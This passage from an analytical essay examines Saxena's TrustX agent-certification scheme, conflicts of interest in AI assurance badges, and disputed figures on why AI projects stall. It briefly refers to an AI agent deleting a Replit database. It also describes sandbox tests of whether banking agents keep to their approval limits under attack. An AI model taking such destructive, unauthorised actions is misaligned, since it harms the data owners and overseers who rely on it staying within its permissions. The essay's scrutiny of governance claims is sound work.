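"The rapid rise of agentic AI demands more than principles—it demands proof," Saxena said in that announcement. TrustX is the Responsible AI Institute's attempt to supply that proof. The Institute's *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance* describes four steps: classify the risk, decide which controls the system needs, check that they exist and work, and issue a badge. The company also receives a file of evidence for regulators. The Institute says that six "regulatory frameworks" now require documented AI governance, but only one, the EU's AI Act, is a law. Most of the others are voluntary standards or security guides.

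TrustX began with health care in December 2025. Saxena told Brave beforehand that it would give AI agents a trust score, like a person's credit score, and named NHS England as a partner. The Responsible AI Institute later listed the partners as the regional body Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, a University of Cambridge laboratory and the health policy charity The King's Fund.

TrustX for Finance followed on 15 June 2026. It lets banks test an agent in a sandbox, a controlled environment cut off from real customers, before they launch it. The tests check whether the agent keeps to its policies and approval limits, including under attack, and whether its behaviour drifts. According to the Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX for Finance* (2026), the risk model, the scoring method and some sample reports are free, while the full library of controls is for members. Each bank owns its test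 records, so outsiders can see how the Institute scores agents but not how a particular bank's agent performed, unless the bank tells them. U.S. Bank and NatWest are founding members, and charter members vote on what becomes the standard, so the banks help write the rules for testing their own agents. They know the work better than most outsiders, but they also benefit if the tests are easy to pass.

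On 10 November 2026 the Responsible AI Institute (2026) launched the TrustX Assurance Lab, which it describes as an independent, vendor-neutral place to test the controls on autonomous AI. It is unclear whether the lab will publish results. Elsewhere, the Institute has publicised the badges of Blackbaud, which makes software for non-profits, but did not name the large British bank whose generative AI system it says it validated.

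### Whether a policy and a badge change anything

A company could adopt the template, earn a badge and leave its systems as they were. Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson compared what the makers of four leading chatbots say about responsible AI with what those companies do, and found a striking disconnect, according to George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025). They studied companies that build AI. A bank that buys AI faces different pressures, but publishing a principle still costs it less than rebuilding a payment system.

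Outside checks help only if the company does not control them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests companies run themselves or assessors they choose. The Institute is open to the same objection, because its members choose and pay it.

Saxena and the Institute accept much of the objection. The Institute tells banks that having a responsible AI policy is no longer enough to satisfy a supervisor, and it offers tests of what an agent actually does. This answers the objection well if the tests are run and someone acts on the results, but less well if a badge is based mainly on documents or the supplier has changed the model since the review.

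A director can find out which kind of program the company has by asking what the program has changed. In the past year, it should have delayed some launches, removed some permissions or sent some systems back for more work. If managers cannot name a case, the director should ask to see the riskiest agent's test results and find out who had the power to stop that agent.

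## Trustworthy AI as a competitive advantage

A program that delays launches and takes permissions away from AI agents costs money, but Saxena says companies get more than safety in return. "Responsible AI is not a roadblock to innovation—it's the infrastructure for it," he wrote in his endorsement of Genpact's *Responsible AI Handbook*. "Intelligence without control is not deployable," he told Inspired Insider.

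Saxena's second statement presumably means that a careful company will not deploy a powerful system until it can control it. Taken literally, the statement is wrong, because companies do deploy badly controlled AI, as in Saxena's own story of the deleted Replit database.

### What companies are supposed to gain

Saxena most often says that governance gets stalled projects into use, because managers will launch a system once they can see how it behaves. He also suggests that trust wins customers. He told Brave that trustworthy AI has to be efficient as well as safe, so that it uses less computing power and energy and emits less carbon.

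A simpler case for governance is that it prevents fines and losses. According to *The AI ethics trust engine*, a 2025 study by the IBM Institute for Business Value, a Berlin bank paid a €300,000 fine after it used AI to deny a credit application without the transparency that EU data law requires. If a bank has a one in twenty chance of such a fine each year, preventing it justifies spending up to about €15,000 a year. But that spending brings in no new customers, and any competitor can do the same.

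A board can support trustworthy AI to protect the company's reputation without believing any of Saxena's three promises. A manager at a global financial firm told IBM that reputational risk was a key factor in justifying his work. His team had reviewed all 165 features of a model used in loan pricing and removed three that had no causal link to a customer's ability to repay.

### Why AI projects stall

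In March 2025 Saxena said that AI projects had "an 82% failure rate" and were not reaching production "because people are scared", according to SiliconANGLE's *Leading the way in safe AI practices* (2025). He gave no source for the number.

The 82 per cent figure does not match the better-known estimates. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, cites the consultancy Capgemini, which found in 2023 that 88 per cent of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global, which found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42 per cent of generative AI pilots. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* says companies dropped at least half of their generative AI projects after a proof of concept. These estimates support the view that many pilots fail, but they do not justify quoting 82 per cent as a finding.

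By late 2025 Saxena was using a different number, telling Brave that less than 5 per cent of projects were going into production. He credited an MIT report. This was *The GenAI Divide* (2025), for which MIT NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, interviewed 150 executives, surveyed 350 employees and looked at 300 AI projects.

The 5 per cent covers only tools made for a particular company or task. Sixty per cent of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20 per cent had piloted one and 5 per cent had put one into production. If all three shares refer to the same organisations, a quarter of those that piloted a tool put one into production, and the headline failure rate of 95 per cent includes many that never ran a pilot. General chatbots did far better, with about 83 per cent of pilots leading to use.

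MIT NANDA also counted a tool as successful only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that worked but helped only a little did not count. The group described its figures as "directionally accurate" because they came from interviews, not company records. The title of a podcast episode with Saxena, *95% of AI Agent Projects Fail to Reach Production*, stretches the number further by applying it to agents, although the MIT study was not limited to them. The title is also out of date, since McKinsey's 2026 survey found more large companies scaling up their use of agents.

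Saxena and MIT NANDA disagree about why companies are stuck. Saxena told Brave that companies do not know how to test an agent, set limits on it and manage it once it is running. MIT NANDA blames a "learning gap", meaning that most of the tools do not remember feedback, adapt to their setting or fit the way people work. It considers it a myth that the biggest obstacles to AI are model quality, legal problems, data and risk.

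One lawyer in the study preferred ChatGPT for first drafts because the $50,000 contract analysis tool her firm had bought was rigid. But she would not trust ChatGPT with important contracts, because it didn't retain clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. Her complaint was about usefulness, and better permissions or audit trails would not have fixed it. Employees in general don't seem very frightened either. At more than 90 per cent of the companies surveyed, workers regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, often without approval.

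Respondents rated resistance to new tools highest among the barriers, and Saxena could count some of that resistance as fear. MIT NANDA attributes it mainly to tools that do not adapt. Saxena's own lesson from Watson, that AI succeeds when a company fits it closely to one domain, explains these findings better than fear does.

Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (2025) reports that mid-sized companies took about 90 days to go from pilot to full use, while large ones took nine months or longer. This also raises doubts about Saxena's argument, because if governance were what moved pilots into full use, large companies should be fastest, since they can afford the most of it. But large companies also have older systems and more complicated work, so the difference does not prove that governance slowed them down.

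Other surveys give Saxena more support. Gartner names inadequate risk controls as one of four reasons for abandoned projects, along with poor data, rising costs and unclear business value. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's 2025 survey of 915 executives, 56 per cent named explainability, ethics, bias or trust as key barriers to adopting AI. Governance can therefore rescue some stalled projects, but not those with bad data or no business need.

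### The 27 per cent figure

The Handbook says that 72 per cent of executives would step back from a generative AI project if gaining its benefits might mean compromising on ethics. It adds that "these same organizations" are 27 per cent more likely to outperform others on revenue growth, and cites IBM's guide for chief executives.

The 72 per cent appears in the chapter on responsible AI in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The CEO's guide to generative AI*, from October 2023, and probably comes from a survey of 200 American executives. The 27 per cent is not in that chapter, or in the same chapter of the book that the institute made from the series. It may come from a newer edition, since IBM later updated at least part of the book with 2024 data, according to a page by Marshall and Bieck.

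IBM also read the 72 per cent as a sign of hesitation, whereas the Handbook presents it as a sign of good judgement. The 2023 chapter puts the figure under a heading about companies that "freeze in the headlights" of unclear regulation, and contrasts them with companies that had dealt with ethical concerns early and could "press on with confidence".

Even if the 27 per cent figure is accurate, it does not show that caution raises revenue. Suppose there are 100 strong companies and 100 weak ones. Sixty of the strong companies and 40 of the weak ones beat their competitors on revenue growth, for reasons unrelated to AI. Strong companies can more easily give up a doubtful project, so 80 of them are cautious, compared with 20 of the weak ones.

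| | Strong companies | Weak companies | Total | Number that outperform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80 | 20 | 100 | 48 + 8 = 56 |
| Not cautious | 20 | 80 | 100 | 12 + 32 = 44 |

Of the cautious companies, 56 per cent outperform, compared with 44 per cent of the others, which makes the cautious ones about 27 per cent more likely to outperform. But caution has no effect here, because 60 per cent of strong companies and 40 per cent of weak ones outperform whether or not they are cautious.

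### Newer evidence on profit, customers and cost

IBM's 2025 study is better because it compares levels of spending. Companies in the top quarter spent at least 10 per cent of their AI budget on ethics, and those in the bottom quarter spent 5 per cent or less. Over two years, the top quarter reported 30 per cent higher operating profit from AI on average. This figure includes only the profit that executives attributed to AI.

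IBM concedes that ethics spending explains a "relatively modest portion" of AI's benefit and that the link most likely reflects how mature a company's use of AI is. As in the example above, companies that are good at AI may both earn more from it and spend more on governing it. In the same survey, 62 per cent of executives reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values, which means many find responsible AI a roadblock at times.

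The IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in Motion* (2026) surveyed 1,006 executives and reports larger differences. Companies that coordinate their AI through shared platforms, which IBM calls "orchestration-led" governance, were 13 times more likely to be scaling AI and got a 15 per cent greater revenue uplift from it. According to an IBM release carried by GovTech, companies with controls built into their systems deploy 16 times more agents than those that govern manually. But scaling may well cause companies to adopt this governance, because a company with thousands of agents has to automate its controls, while one with five can manage them on a spreadsheet. A company could test whether the controls help it scale by giving them to half of its business units first and comparing how many projects each half launches.

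The evidence on customers is thinner. Executives in the 2025 study estimated that AI ethics had improved their customer satisfaction and retention scores by 22 per cent in a year, but they were judging their own work. According to IBM's 2023 chapter, 37 per cent of consumers had switched brands to protect their privacy. This shows that some people act on distrust, but not that they look for well-governed AI.

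Trust probably matters more when one business sells to another. A head of procurement told MIT NANDA that so many vendors were offering AI that establishing trust was the real challenge. The buyer relied on recommendations from peers, so a badge would have to compete with those. If most vendors earned the badge, buyers might require it, and it would then be a condition of bidding rather than an advantage.

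Saxena's promise about cost and energy is the easiest to test, because a company can check its computing bill, but he gave Brave no figures. A spending limit on a runaway agent saves money, but controls also use computing power, especially when a second AI system checks the first. If the checks add 10 per cent to the bill and prevent waste worth 6 per cent, the company pays more, though it may still want them for safety. *AI in Motion* reports that "AI irregularities" cost 29 per cent less at companies with orchestration-led governance, which is better evidence for avoiding losses than for saving energy.

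### Why companies still need persuading

Companies would not need Saxena to urge them to adopt trustworthy AI if it plainly made money. *Why Top Management Should Focus on Responsible AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reported a 2022 survey in which 82 per cent of managers said responsible AI should be on top management's agenda, but only 55 per cent said it was. In the same article, Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, called for more evidence on whether putting it on that agenda does good or harm. Boards have often pushed for speed instead. In 2023, chief executives told IBM that they felt over six times more pressure from their boards to speed up generative AI than to slow it down.

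Saxena's own view that enforcement and disasters drive technology forward also counts against him, because it leaves out profit.

Companies sometimes neglect things that pay, particularly when the benefit is hard to measure. MIT NANDA found that companies put much of their AI money into sales and marketing, where results are easy to count, although back-office work often gave better returns. Prevented breaches are even harder to count, so the lack of enthusiasm is a reason for doubt but does not settle the question.

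On the panel that PwC published, Jenn Kosar said that the largest and most mature companies report a return from governance, including better customer engagement and satisfaction. She based this on conversations with clients and on PwC's surveys, and gave no numbers. She said smaller companies often lack money, but the problem is wider, since 60 per cent of executives in IBM's 2025 survey called a lack of money a key obstacle. If only rich companies can afford good governance, the link between governance and success partly reflects their wealth.

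Rajeev Ronanki, who now runs the health payments company Lyric, wanted to change how people present governance. He compared it to broccoli, which nobody wants at a party but people might eat if it prevented a hangover. At the insurer Elevance Health, he said, his office was next to that of the head of internal audit, who would tell him to shut down each AI system he released. He concluded that trust has to grow faster than risk, and that companies should treat governance and safety as "conditions for scaling".

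Ronanki's framing is accurate when a control lets a company do something it would otherwise have refused to do, as when a bank launches a refund agent only after its payment system can block refunds to the wrong accounts. In other cases, the framing only makes a cost sound better. Ronanki also favored less control for some work. He thought health care companies should move faster on administrative work, "even if it's not entirely safe", because people already make so many expensive mistakes there, but be much more careful with treatment.

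### Saxena's commercial interest

Trustwise and the Responsible AI Institute both gain if executives believe that trust wins business. Saxena is open about this. When Ronanki told the panel that investors should judge companies on their AI strategy, and that safety would follow from the pursuit of profit, Saxena joked about hiring him as a "marketing spokesperson" and called it "the story line exactly for the control layer". He also said he wants to be able to tell his grandchild that he put the right safeguards in place. He may be sincere, but his promises still need evidence from someone with less to gain.

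That evidence is scarce. IBM sells AI governance tools, PwC sells assurance, and Genpact sells AI services and says it did not verify the outside data in the Handbook. The study that contradicts Saxena may also be biased. Kahn points out that NANDA develops technology for AI agents and might benefit from a finding that current tools fail, though he saw no sign that this interest had skewed the results.

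Trustwise could answer the concern by letting an outside researcher publish results for all its customers, including the failures. The researcher would need to know how many pilots reached production, how long they took and how similar projects did without the software. The Institute could publish how many applicants it turns down for a badge, and whether badge holders later have fewer incidents or win more contracts than similar companies. It should also say which badge holders buy from Trustwise, and keep Saxena out of their assessments.

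A board can ask managers now for a list of the company's stalled AI projects and why each one stalled. If most are waiting for someone to approve the risk, Saxena's program could help restart them, but better controls will not help if most have poor data or no clear purpose.
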